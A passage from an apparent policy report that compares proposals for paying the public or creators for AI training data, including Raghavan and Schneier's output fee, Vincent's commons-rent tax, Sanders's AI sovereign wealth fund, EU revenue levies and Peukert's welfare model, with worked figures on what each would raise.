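*The AI Dividend* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2023) proposes a fee that avoids valuation entirely. Any organisation with more than $10 million in annual revenue would pay it when its AI generates text, images or other output for use in the United States. Foreign providers would owe the fee whatever their size, so that American companies couldn't avoid it through offshore subsidiaries. The Department of Commerce would keep at most 1% of the money for administration and pay out the rest every quarter in equal shares to all American adults. In return, companies would get a compulsory licence to train on public data.

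The suggested fee for text starts at $0.001 per word, or about $750 per million tokens, since a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. At the end of 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the fee would have been 75 times OpenAI's price and 30 times Anthropic's. Even a model priced at $100 per million output tokens in December 2026 would cost $850 with the fee, or 8.5 times as much.

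Raghavan and Schneier argued that a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text with ChatGPT would still be affordable for most uses, because hiring people costs so much more. That is reasonable for a 400-word letter, for which the fee would be 40 cents. But AI agents now write code, test it, rewrite it and keep long notes for themselves. The fee is owed when a model first produces a word, so it would presumably cover text that no customer ever reads. An agent that generated two million words in a day would owe $2,000.

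*The AI Dividend*, the essay version of the plan on Schneier on Security, predicts an annual payment of "a couple hundred dollars per person". A payment of $200 requires 200,000 generated words a year for each recipient, or about 550 a day. Heavy use of agents could easily reach that total if words stayed cheap, but the fee would raise their price enough to stop much of this use.

A smaller fee would avoid this problem but raise very little. A 5% fee on a price of $25 per million tokens would be $1.25, so 200,000 words would bring in about 33 cents. A percentage of revenue, as in Mistral's proposal, would work better.

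The National Taxpayers Union's *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay* raises a different objection to data taxes, that consumers would end up paying them. This applies well to a per-word fee, because every large provider would owe the same amount per word and none would lose customers to a rival by passing it on. The dividend would then mostly transfer money from people who use AI a lot to people who use it a little. Supporters might be happy with that, but it isn't the same as taking a share of the companies' profits.

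### Taxing presumed use of the commons

In June 2026 Nick Vincent, who led the 2019 simulations, proposed a "presumptive commons-rent tax", which is meant to keep the link with data without estimating the value of each person's contribution. The "commons" includes Wikipedia, public domain books, open-source code, web crawls and the traces people leave when they use online services. "Rent" means profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business.

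The tax authority would assume that a highly capable and profitable AI system owes a good part of its value to the commons, unless the company could show otherwise. In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents and the law presumes that half comes from the commons, so the company pays tax on $5 billion. If the company can show that licensed or otherwise fairly acquired data accounts for half of the model's capability, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion.

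Vincent doesn't set a tax rate in the example, and the 50% presumption is a placeholder. At an invented rate of 20%, the tax would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. The company would save money if the necessary data and evidence cost less than $500 million a year. This gives it a reason to pay creators directly, which a flat tax on revenue doesn't.

To lower its bill, a company would list its datasets, document how it acquired each one, and record how much of each it used at each stage of training. It would also train models with and without particular datasets to see which abilities depend on them. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and the tax authority would set the rules. The company could also lower its bill by giving something back, for instance by publishing weights or supporting Wikipedia. A developer that trained on another model's output would take on the obligations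 attached to that model's training data, so it couldn't escape the tax through distillation.

The experiments are the weakest part, because datasets overlap. Suppose the translation company licensed Ana's dictionary and copied Ben's from the web. If the program works just as well without Ben's dictionary, the company could claim that it owes nothing to the web. But it would get the same result if it left out Ana's instead. Auditors would have to average each dataset's contribution over different combinations of datasets, which is the Shapley calculation again. This calculation is much more practical for ten large datasets than for a billion people, although the company would still have to test small models and argue that the results apply to its largest one.

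Vincent acknowledges other problems. Capability also comes from computing power and better methods, so a company with clever engineers might pay for data it hardly used. Companies could gain influence over their auditors. He also expects the link between capability and public data to weaken eventually.

### Senator Sanders's stock tax

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a much larger plan. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the biggest American AI companies. A government fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would use their voting rights to block decisions it considered harmful. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend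 could pay "more than $1,000 to everyone in America".

Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or roughly $1,020 for each of about 343 million residents. But according to its summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also let the government spend the money on other things such as health care, education and housing. Spending just 2% of it that way would reduce each cheque to $1,000.

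Finding the $350 billion is harder. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the dividends companies pay to shareholders, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own only half the shares and companies pay dividends equally on every share, they would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total to send it $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable.

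Technology companies usually reinvest their earnings, and Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, puts the promised 5% at about ten times what technology stocks typically pay in cash. At a tenth of the promised rate, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. It could raise more by selling shares if Congress allowed it, but it would lose the votes attached to them, which Sanders wants it to use. Cameron also expects the shares to lose value once the government takes half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow the companies down.

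Sanders cites Alaska's Permanent Fund as a precedent. That fund holds about $89 billion, built up mostly from oil money, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Alaska could pay more if it didn't also spend part of the fund's income on public services. But its fund has about $120,000 of assets per resident, while Sanders's would have $20,000, so he is promising the same payment from a sixth of the assets.

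The threshold would also give growing companies a strong reason to keep their annual AI sales just under $200 million, because a company would owe nothing until its sales reached that level, then half its stock. Analysts quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. The bill has rules against this, but they would do less to stop founders from starting new companies in countries such as Canada.

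Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### Rival funds and voluntary payments

Public ownership of AI shares has support beyond Sanders. The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue for a one-time tax on generative AI companies, payable in shares, partly to compensate creators and the wider public for the use of their work. President Trump said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", but he has published no plan.

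OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Cameron notes that the company later floated giving the government a 5% stake alongside other AI companies, and that, according to another news report, its chief executive, Sam Altman, privately denied such a plan. If all the companies covered by Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would hold about $700 billion. A 5% payout would then be about $100 a person, leaving open where the cash would come from.

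AI companies may also benefit from giving shares to a public fund. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that such a fund could end up protecting them from regulation and competition. A government that pays its citizens out of OpenAI's dividends would lose money whenever it fined OpenAI or helped a rival. Norway's oil fund has less of this problem because it invests in thousands of companies around the world.

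Some companies already pay for data without a dividend scheme. Vincent and Hecht describe how Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, set up a fund for its contributors when it partnered with OpenAI. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a scheme from Parallel, a start-up that builds a search engine for AI agents. Index pays publishers and independent creators when agents use their work, based on estimated Shapley values. Estimating these values is much more realistic here than for training data, because an answer that draws on ten web pages has only 1,024 possible combinations of sources, and testing one presumably means writing another answer rather than training another model. But these payments go to identifiable suppliers, so they wouldn't reach the nurse with her restaurant reviews.

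People who produce information could also bargain collectively with AI companies. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that this would spread power beyond a few of those companies. It also calls for research on better ways to trace how data affects a model, since a group bargains better if it knows what its data is worth. But the general public can't bargain by withholding writing that companies already have.

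### Which schemes depend on using public data?

A simple test is to ask what would happen to a developer that built an excellent model entirely from data it had licensed.

| Scheme | What triggers the charge | What this developer would owe | Who would benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California working group | Reliance on user data | The tax, if it also stored a lot of user data | Californians, through public goods |
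| Raghavan and Schneier | Generated output | Usually the full fee | American adults, equally |
| Vincent | Rents from capable AI | Little or nothing, if it could prove its case | The public, through national or international funds |
| Sanders | AI sales of $200 million | Half its stock | Americans, through cheques and services |

Only Vincent's tax clearly falls as a developer relies less on public data. Raghavan and Schneier exempt a product from their fee only if the creators of all its training data gave explicit permission for AI use when they created it. A product trained on a newspaper's 2015 archive, licensed in 2026, wouldn't qualify, because nobody asked the journalists for that permission in 2015. The fee therefore works more like a general charge on AI output.

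Sanders's bill is a general claim on AI wealth. Its summary justifies the tax on the grounds that models learned from billions of books, songs, photographs and conversations, but a company would owe the tax whether or not it had used such material. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that the tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics, as well as models trained with enough computing power. A company that only rents out AI chips could therefore owe half its stock without having trained a model on any web pages.

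The comparison with Alaska fails for a similar reason. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who points out that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The American government doesn't own the text on the web. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more straightforward argument for a general tax. He thinks that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for long-term income support. This argument doesn't depend on whether AI companies licensed their training data.

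If public data is the reason for the payment, it is also hard to explain why only Americans should get it, since people all over the world wrote that data. Raghavan and Schneier answer that every country can charge its own fee on AI used within its borders. This works for a fee on output, because Kenya can charge for words generated there, but not for a one-time tax on stock. Once the United States had taken half of a company, a Wikipedia editor in Nairobi would have no claim on the American fund, and her government would have little chance of taking the other half.

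## Do the sums work?

At current revenues, a 1.5% levy on what Anthropic and OpenAI earn in the EU would raise roughly $400 million a year, or less than a dollar per EU resident. The money could substantially help a fund for authors or Wikipedia, but it wouldn't be worth sending to individuals.

### What 1, 1.5 and 5 per cent would raise

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic's was $81 billion, according to its stock market filing (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Together they make about $131 billion. Google and Microsoft also sell AI, but much of it comes inside search, cloud and office products, so the revenue from it is hard to isolate.

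The table assumes that a fifth of the $131 billion comes from the EU, which is a guess, and that administration takes 10%. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, found an average overhead of 10.1% among the European collecting societies whose figures he could get.

A 1.5% rate on $131 billion yields $1.97 billion. Administrative costs reduce this to $1.77 billion, or 21 cents for each of 8.3 billion people. In the EU, the same rate on $26.2 billion yields $393 million, or $354 million after costs, which is 79 cents for each of 450 million residents.

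| Rate | Raised worldwide | After costs | Per person alive | Raised in the EU | After costs | Per EU resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $1.31 billion | $1.18 billion | 14 cents | $262 million | $236 million | 52 cents |
| 1.5% | $1.97 billion | $1.77 billion | 21 cents | $393 million | $354 million | 79 cents |
| 5% | $6.55 billion | $5.90 billion | 71 cents | $1.31 billion | $1.18 billion | $2.62 |

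Even if revenue rose tenfold, a 1.5% levy would pay each EU resident less than $8 a year. A much smaller total would make a difference to institutions. If libraries, archives and open knowledge projects received a fifth of the $354 million, they would share about $71 million, roughly a third of what the Wikimedia Foundation spends each year.

These figures probably overstate what a levy would collect for 2026, because a growing company's annualised revenue exceeds its actual revenue for the year. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's actual revenue at $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter revenue is a quarter of the annualised $81 billion, the year's total will be about $53.5 billion, a third less than the annualised figure.

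A levy law would also have to define revenue more tightly than accounting rules do. If a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. With a 1.5% levy, that difference would change what OpenAI owes by about $300 million a year. Defining revenue as what customers pay, regardless of who bills them, would treat both companies alike.

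### What each work would get

Dividing by works gives very different answers depending on which works count. This table shares out the $1.77 billion that a worldwide 1.5% levy would leave after costs:

| Works sharing the money | Number | Payment per work each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books in the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement | About 482,000 | $3,700 |
| All books ever published, by Google's 2010 estimate | About 130 million | $14 |
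| Web documents left in Olmo 3's crawl after filtering and removing duplicates | 9.7 billion | 18 cents |

In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book before legal fees. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the company paid a $450 million instalment on 19 August 2026 and must pay the second by 25 September 2027. The settlement is a poor guide to the price of a licence. Anthropic had already persuaded the trial judge that training on books was fair use, and it was settling claims about pirated copies, for which American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful. The settlement also gave it no right to train future models on the books. Paying $3,100 for each of the 130 million books ever published would cost about $400 billion, three times the two companies' combined annual revenue.

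Voluntary deals are a better guide. In late 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors to accept a three-year AI licence reportedly worth $5,000 a title, split equally with the publisher, which gives an author about $830 a year. News reports put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year and OpenAI's with News Corp at more than $250 million over five years. Peukert's total of at least $300 million for all such deals by September 2025 therefore looks low.

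A levy that pays $14 would look small to a novelist offered $830 a year under a contract, but most authors are offered no contract and would usually get nothing without the levy. Contract prices are also for the books and archives developers most want, and they would fall quickly if developers had to buy everything.

A single rate also doesn't reflect how much each product depends on creative work. *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems* (Farchy and Blain, 2025), a report for the French culture ministry, proposes three levels of payment. Developers would pay least for general-purpose models, more for specialised cultural and media models, and most for specialised models whose output competes with the works. Payments at every level would be based on what the model earns once in use, since developing a model earns nothing by itself. Farchy and Blain reject prices that depend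 on the training stage, because a developer could buy text cheaply for pre-training and then use it for fine-tuning, where it is worth much more.

### The cost of writing the data again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what the developers of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 would have had to pay people to write the training data from scratch. Even at deliberately low wages, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

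Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens are about 4.4 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour for $5 an hour, producing that much text would take roughly 4.4 billion hours and cost $22 billion. The speed and wage are invented, and a wage closer to what journalists or programmers earn would multiply the cost several times.

This estimate is good evidence that developers received something very valuable, but weak evidence about the right fee. No developer would commission 4.4 trillion words of web pages at that price, because it could train on less text or pay for better text. The words also already exist, and any number of developers can use them, so one payment of $22 billion could in principle cover the whole industry for years. The estimate supports a payment much larger than 1.5% of revenue on grounds of fairness, but it gives almost no support for a payment as an incentive,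 because no payment can now change whether people wrote those pages.

### Peukert's model

Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, bases his study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee entirely on incentives. He separates existing works from new ones. Paying for existing works cannot produce more of them, so the economic reason to pay is to keep new works coming, because AI loses value as its data goes out of date.

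His evidence that the flow is at risk comes from stock photography. Lin found that creators on a platform that used their images for training produced 21% less, while output on a comparison platform held steady. Peukert and co-authors found that uploads to Unsplash, a free photo site, fell by about 20% after it released images for commercial AI use, and that the new uploads were less novel and varied. Goldberg and Lam found a similar drop in images made without AI after another platform began accepting AI-made ones. Huang and colleagues found that contributions fell on a platform that introduced generative AI and rose on a rival that banned it.

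Peukert acknowledges that none of these studies can show why creators held back. The reason matters for policy, because a royalty might reassure a photographer who resents unpaid training but would do much less for one whose customers now generate their own pictures. Some of the missing photographs may also have gone to other sites.

The model puts a value on AI in this way:

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

- A is how much users value AI.
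- D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of it that developers may use.
- γ measures how much gaps in coverage hurt. Peukert sets it at 2.88, so losing 2% of the works costs about 6% of the value.
- μ is freshness: the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace what has gone out of date, with a maximum of 1.
- m is how sensitive the value of AI is to freshness. Peukert sets it at 0.5.

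Companies sell AI at a price that depends on A and on how strongly they compete, and they pay a royalty, r, on their sales, S. Collecting societies keep a fraction of the royalties, τ, for administration. The rest, (1 − τ) × r × S, pays for new works. Total welfare is consumer surplus (what users gain beyond what they pay), plus companies' profits and creators' income, minus the costs of administration and of making the new works.

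Peukert then compares four policies: an exception without payment, the same exception with an opt-out, a licensing market in which owners must agree first, and a statutory licence.

Peukert's inputs are mostly American. In an online experiment, researchers offered people money to give up AI and used their answers to estimate a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year in the United States, compared with $7 billion of industry revenue. Peukert uses a lower figure for American AI revenue, about $2.25 billion. He assumes that without payment the flow of new works falls by 21.4%, as on Unsplash, and that 1.5% of the stock goes out of date each month.

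| Policy | Total welfare each year |
| --- | --- |
| Statutory licence at the best royalty | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | $73.9 billion |

The statutory licence comes out best because it is the only option that combines full access, new works and low prices. Under the exception, access is also full, but freshness falls to 0.786. With m at 0.5, this reduces A by about 11%, and since welfare grows with the square of A, it reduces welfare by about 21%. Nearly the whole $19 billion gap between the statutory licence and the exception therefore depends on one estimate from one photo site. The opt-out does worse than the exception because it removes works without paying for new ones. Licensing funds new works, but creators bargain for so much that high prices drive users away, and users'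 surplus is $54.9 billion, compared with $96.7 billion under the statutory licence.

After the cost of making the extra works, creators keep $32.2 billion a year in the licensing market but only $3 million under the statutory licence. The second figure is so small because the best royalty in this model just covers that cost.

### How wrong could the fee be?

Peukert's results imply that the best royalty is about half of AI revenue, though he calls it "modest". Administration costs $243 million, which is 10% of royalties, so royalties come to $2.43 billion. Companies keep about $2.3 billion, so royalties are about 51% of the $4.73 billion total.

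The rate is high because the revenue in the model is tiny by current standards. If half of Anthropic's and OpenAI's $131 billion now comes from the United States, $2.43 billion would be less than 4% of the US share. That is still more than double the 1.5% reported for Mistral's levy, but in the same range as the other European proposals. The calculation assumes that sustaining new works costs no more than it did in 2025, which is doubtful now that AI competes with more kinds of work.

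A fee that is too high does less damage than one that is too low. A high fee raises prices a little and gives creators more than they need, but the loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. A low fee leaves new works unfunded, and the loss grows in direct proportion to the error. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side.

He gives formulas for how far off the fee can be before a licensing market does better, but no figures. Running his equations with the published values suggests that the statutory licence does better at royalties between roughly a quarter and 97% of revenue, so a regulator aiming at 51% could miss by a wide margin and still beat the market. The range is this wide mainly because the model assumes that AI companies compete almost perfectly and that users value AI at about forty times what they pay for it. It narrows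 if a few companies dominate, if administration is expensive or if new works cost more to make.

That last condition is the weakest. Peukert assumes a new work costs $1.64, based on an estimate for songs in 2011. Taken at face value, that would not cover a musician's basic supplies, let alone a newspaper investigation. He also assumes that the royalty pool buys new works, but collecting societies often pay according to past sales, so part of the money would go to publishers and authors' heirs. Peukert recognises the problem with publishers and wants strict standards for the societies. A fund that commissions new work, like the one Mensch proposes, would fit Peukert's model better than payment for past use.

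### Users would pay most of it

Peukert also finds that users, not AI companies, would bear most of the cost. When companies compete hard, they sell at close to cost and have little profit to cover a royalty, so they raise prices. If a provider passed on a 1.5% levy in full, a €20 subscription would rise to about €20.30. A European levy would then mostly move money from European users to European creators, although politicians tend to describe it as a charge on Silicon Valley companies.

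The companies' accounts make this plausible. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a $974 million profit in the second. A worldwide levy of 1.5% on revenue would have added $255 million to that loss, and a 5% levy $850 million. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) quotes audited figures from press reports showing that OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, so a charge on profits would have collected nothing from it that year.

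Companies that lose money might pass a levy on to investors for a while if they are fighting for market share, so the cost could reach users late. It would still be reasonable to ask users to bear it, since they get most of the value of AI in Peukert's figures and 30 cents on a subscription is unlikely to drive many away. The same case would be harder to make for a royalty of half of revenue, which roughly doubles the price in his model.

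### What the industry-funded studies measure

Two studies that oppose mandatory payment predict much larger losses than Peukert does.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank the Lisbon Council, compares Europe's opt-out with a rule requiring permission for every work. Meta funded the research. Biga estimates that an exception with no restrictions would add €1.2 trillion to EU GDP by 2035. Under his estimates, the present opt-out preserves €942 billion of that compared with a permission rule and forgoes the other €258 billion. He adds that fees at this early stage could also hurt creators by preventing the growth of an industry that might pay them later.

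His €258 billion figure applies to a rule that hardly anyone proposes for the whole web. By his own reasoning, a levy like Open Future's, which would end opt-outs for publicly available content, should recover some of that amount, and the gain would have to be weighed against the cost of the fee.

The larger claim comes from Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, a report by the Danish firm Implement Consulting Group. Google and CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, commissioned it. It warns that restricting text and data mining would put €600 billion of European output a year at risk, in four parts:

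| Source of the loss | Annual loss | What it rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less powerful AI | €275 billion | Tests of models trained without copyrighted data |
| Slower adoption | €175 billion | An assumed delay of one year |
| Less productive research | €90 billion | Both of the above |
| Less AI development in the EU | €60 billion | Less access to training data |

The €275 billion figure depends on an experiment with Apertus, the Swiss model. Its developers fine-tuned the same base model on two sets of examples, one of them filtered by licence. With the filtered set, the score on a test of step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.51 to 0.25, though simpler tasks were barely affected. This is a good argument against making developers do without copyrighted material, but the experiment measured the effect of losing the data, not of paying for it. A levy or statutory licence that guaranteed access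 would preserve the higher score.

The €175 billion figure is harder to dismiss. Uncertainty about new rules could slow European companies down whatever the rules say, and a levy would take years to negotiate. But Thelle and colleagues assume the one-year delay instead of estimating it, and companies already face uncertainty while courts decide how far the mining exception extends. A levy that settled the question might shorten the delay.

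They also cite Peukert's earlier finding that AI research and start-ups grow faster in countries with broad copyright exceptions. Peukert puts the difference at about 0.5% and describes it as a correlation, because these countries differ in many other ways. He accepts the evidence that access matters but recommends a statutory licence, which also provides access.

In ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe*, the think tank, whose supporters have included large technology companies, argues that mandatory licensing is unworkable. Its reasons are:

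- No technology can trace a model's value to individual works and pay for each in proportion.
- Developers can train abroad, and would probably leave European data out of their models.
- Most of the money would go to collecting societies and large media companies.
- Voluntary deals are already emerging, and a compulsory scheme would crowd them out.
- Training is only part of the dispute, since AI services also look up articles live and could license works for users to read or remix.

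The objection about tracing is right, but it rules out only schemes that pay according to contribution. Device levies have worked for decades without any record of who copied what. The prediction that developers would leave out European data makes sense for a licence that charges for particular works. Under a levy on all European sales, however, a developer that left out French text would pay the same amount and have a worse product for French customers.

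ITIF's strongest point is about who gets the money. The division by works above supports it, because $14 a book is trivial to a novelist but substantial to a publisher with 100,000 titles. ITIF concedes that paid deals are evidence of value in creative work, which the mining exception lets developers take for free. It still prefers voluntary markets, but these mostly serve the same large publishers that it expects to capture a compulsory scheme.

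### Would developers leave?

Developers can respond to a charge by moving their training or by leaving the market. A charge on training in Europe gives them a reason to train elsewhere, which they can do without losing customers. Biga is right that training is easy to move. A charge on local sales gives them no reason to move training, because the charge would be the same whether a model was trained in Paris or Oregon. The law would have to define local sales by the customer's location, as VAT on digital services does, or providers could avoid the charge by invoicing from elsewhere.

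Leaving the market is a more serious threat, and companies have carried it out. Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014 after a new law required payment to publishers, and visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 14%, according to studies that Peukert cites. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023 when a similar law took effect. But both companies earned little directly from showing news and could drop it while keeping the rest of their business in the country, whereas an AI company that leaves Europe gives up all its sales there.

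A provider will stay in the EU as long as the levy costs less than it earns there. The company in the comparison of levy designs has €10 billion of revenue worldwide and €2 billion in the EU. If serving its EU customers costs €1.4 billion, its EU business contributes €600 million towards research and other fixed costs. A 1.5% levy on EU sales would take €30 million of that and a 5% levy €100 million, so the company would stay even if it made a loss overall. Voss's fee on worldwide turnover would take €500 million at 5% and €700 million at 7%, and at the higher rate the company would do better to leave. A levy on EU sales would have the same effect only if it exceeded 30%, as Peukert's original 51% did.

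Europe could still get products later. Thelle and colleagues report that major AI products have reached it at least four months late, and some more than twelve, partly because companies held them back over legal doubts. A charge set at a predictable percentage of sales probably adds little to that delay, but a rule that lets regulators bar a model over disputed training data could add a lot.

A levy on EU sales would cost European developers a larger share of their revenue than their foreign rivals, because they make more of their sales in the EU. At 1.5%, a company with 80% of its sales in the EU would pay 1.2% of its total revenue, while one with 20% there would pay 0.3%. Moving either company's headquarters to California wouldn't change these figures.

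## Would conditions entrench the largest companies?

A charge that costs every developer the same amount would favour the largest companies, while one set as a percentage of revenue mostly wouldn't. A small developer needs about as much text as a large one, because a chatbot with ten thousand customers has to learn the same language and facts as one with a billion.

### A flat fee and a revenue share

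Suppose one company earns €10 billion a year from AI, a start-up earns €20 million, and both want to train on the same newspaper archives. Under a flat licence, the publishers charge each of them €5 million a year, and each spends another €1 million on lawyers and on filtering out articles the licence doesn't cover. Under a revenue share, each pays 1.5% of what it earns.

| | Large company | Start-up |
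| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | €10 billion | €20 million |
| Cost of the flat licence | €6 million | €6 million |
| Share of revenue it takes | 0.06% | 30% |
| Cost of the revenue share | €150 million | €300,000 |
| Share of revenue it takes | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The large company pays 25 times as much under the revenue share, so it should prefer a flat licence even at a much higher price. A flat licence of €100 million a year would still save it money but would put the start-up out of business.

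Finding copyright owners is a fixed cost too. It might cost €100 million to find two million authors and reach terms with them, before any fees, which is 1% of the large company's annual revenue and five times the start-up's. Christophe Geiger, the law professor who wants a statutory payment to replace the opt-out, argues in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that deal-by-deal licensing will favour technology giants because only they can afford it. He would have developers share part of their revenue through collecting societies instead.

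A percentage charge still burdens some companies more than others. If the start-up spends €200,000 a year on reporting its revenue, its total cost rises from 1.5% to 2.5% of revenue. A 1.5% charge also takes half the profit of a company with a 3% margin, but only a twentieth of the profit of one with a 30% margin. Companies can pass some of the charge on to customers because their competitors face the same rate. These effects are small compared with a fee that takes 30% of revenue.

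### Who has signed with whom

Large companies dominate the licensing deals that have become public. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counts 91, of which OpenAI signed 24, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. The newsletter quotes a former Meta negotiator who thinks there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, so the public deals may not represent the whole market. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), which lists more than 40 deals with news and other publishers, names OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft as the main buyers. It warns that most of the reported terms have not been confirmed by both sides.

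Few of these deals seem to lock out competitors. *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*, from the same newsletter, describes non-exclusive terms as the norm and cites deals by Shutterstock, Reddit, Axel Springer and the Associated Press. *The Atlantic* can also sublicense its articles to other developers through an intermediary, ProRata.

But a start-up that is allowed to buy an archive may still be unable to afford it. Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year, according to the journalism magazine CJR, which is about the whole revenue of the start-up in the example. A publisher could sell the same articles to a start-up for much less, since a second copy costs it almost nothing, but it has little reason to do so if a €50,000 contract takes its lawyers as long to negotiate as a €20 million one. A publisher that had promised its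 first customer the best price would also have to give that customer the lower price.

Publishers can also choose their customers. The *Times* is suing OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon. This freedom lets a publisher refuse a developer it distrusts, but it means a newcomer depends on the goodwill of companies that may already earn millions from its rivals.

Collective licences have worked better for small developers, though on a tiny scale. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Danish Presidency* (2025), a reply to a Danish government questionnaire, describes a non-exclusive 2024 agreement between the French society SACD and Genario, which makes an AI tool for scriptwriters. Genario pays a percentage of its revenue, but the agreement doesn't cover the general-purpose model underneath its tool, whose developer would need its own permission. The Wikimedia Foundation's paid feed also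 has small customers, including the language model developer Pleias.

Exclusive digitisation agreements are a more serious barrier. If a library gives one company sole rights to its scans for ten years, rivals can't buy access at any price. A government could prevent this by requiring public collections to offer every developer the same terms, with a fee based on revenue.

### Does free data help newcomers?

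Free access to data favours large companies too, because they have the computing power to use it. Vincent accepts that open data may benefit well-resourced private firms more than nonprofits or public AI projects. The Apertus 1.5 project's 9 million GPU-hours would cost €27 million at a hypothetical price of €3 an hour. A start-up with €20 million of revenue couldn't afford that even if all its training data were free.

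The cost of computing is a good reason to think that free data doesn't create equal competition, but a poor reason to charge a flat fee, because a start-up would then have to pay for both the computing and the data. A charge helps newcomers only if large companies pay more and the money buys something newcomers lack, such as time on public supercomputers.

Unclear rules can hurt newcomers as much as high prices. Vincent expects the current ambiguity to benefit only a few companies in the long run. Anthropic was able to agree to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and stay in business, but a $15 million claim could bankrupt a start-up.

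Established developers also copied much of the web before site owners objected. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) checked FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web dataset, against sites' crawler rules in January 2025 and found that about 8% of its tokens came from sites that by then blocked AI crawlers. A newcomer that respects today's rules can't collect those pages, but an older company may still have them. A fee on new copying would not reduce this advantage, whereas a charge on current revenue would apply to both companies.

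### How good are models trained only on open text?

A newcomer could avoid licence fees by training only on openly licensed or out-of-copyright text. *The Common Pile v0.1*, the best-known attempt, collected 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and Wikipedia. Filtering reduced this to 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, about a thirteenth the size of Olmo 3's training mixture.

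They used this text to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. To reach those totals they had to repeat many sources, some up to 16 times for the larger run. The table compares the results with models of similar size trained on unlicensed web text. The scores are percentages, and the average covers eleven tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Short programs (HumanEval) |
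| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comma, shorter run | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, longer run | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma therefore matched Meta's 2023 models with the same amount of training, and did better on exams and code. It did much worse at choosing a sensible ending for an everyday scene, probably because blogs, hobby sites and tutorials rarely carry an open licence. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was far ahead, though it had 18 to 36 times as much training.

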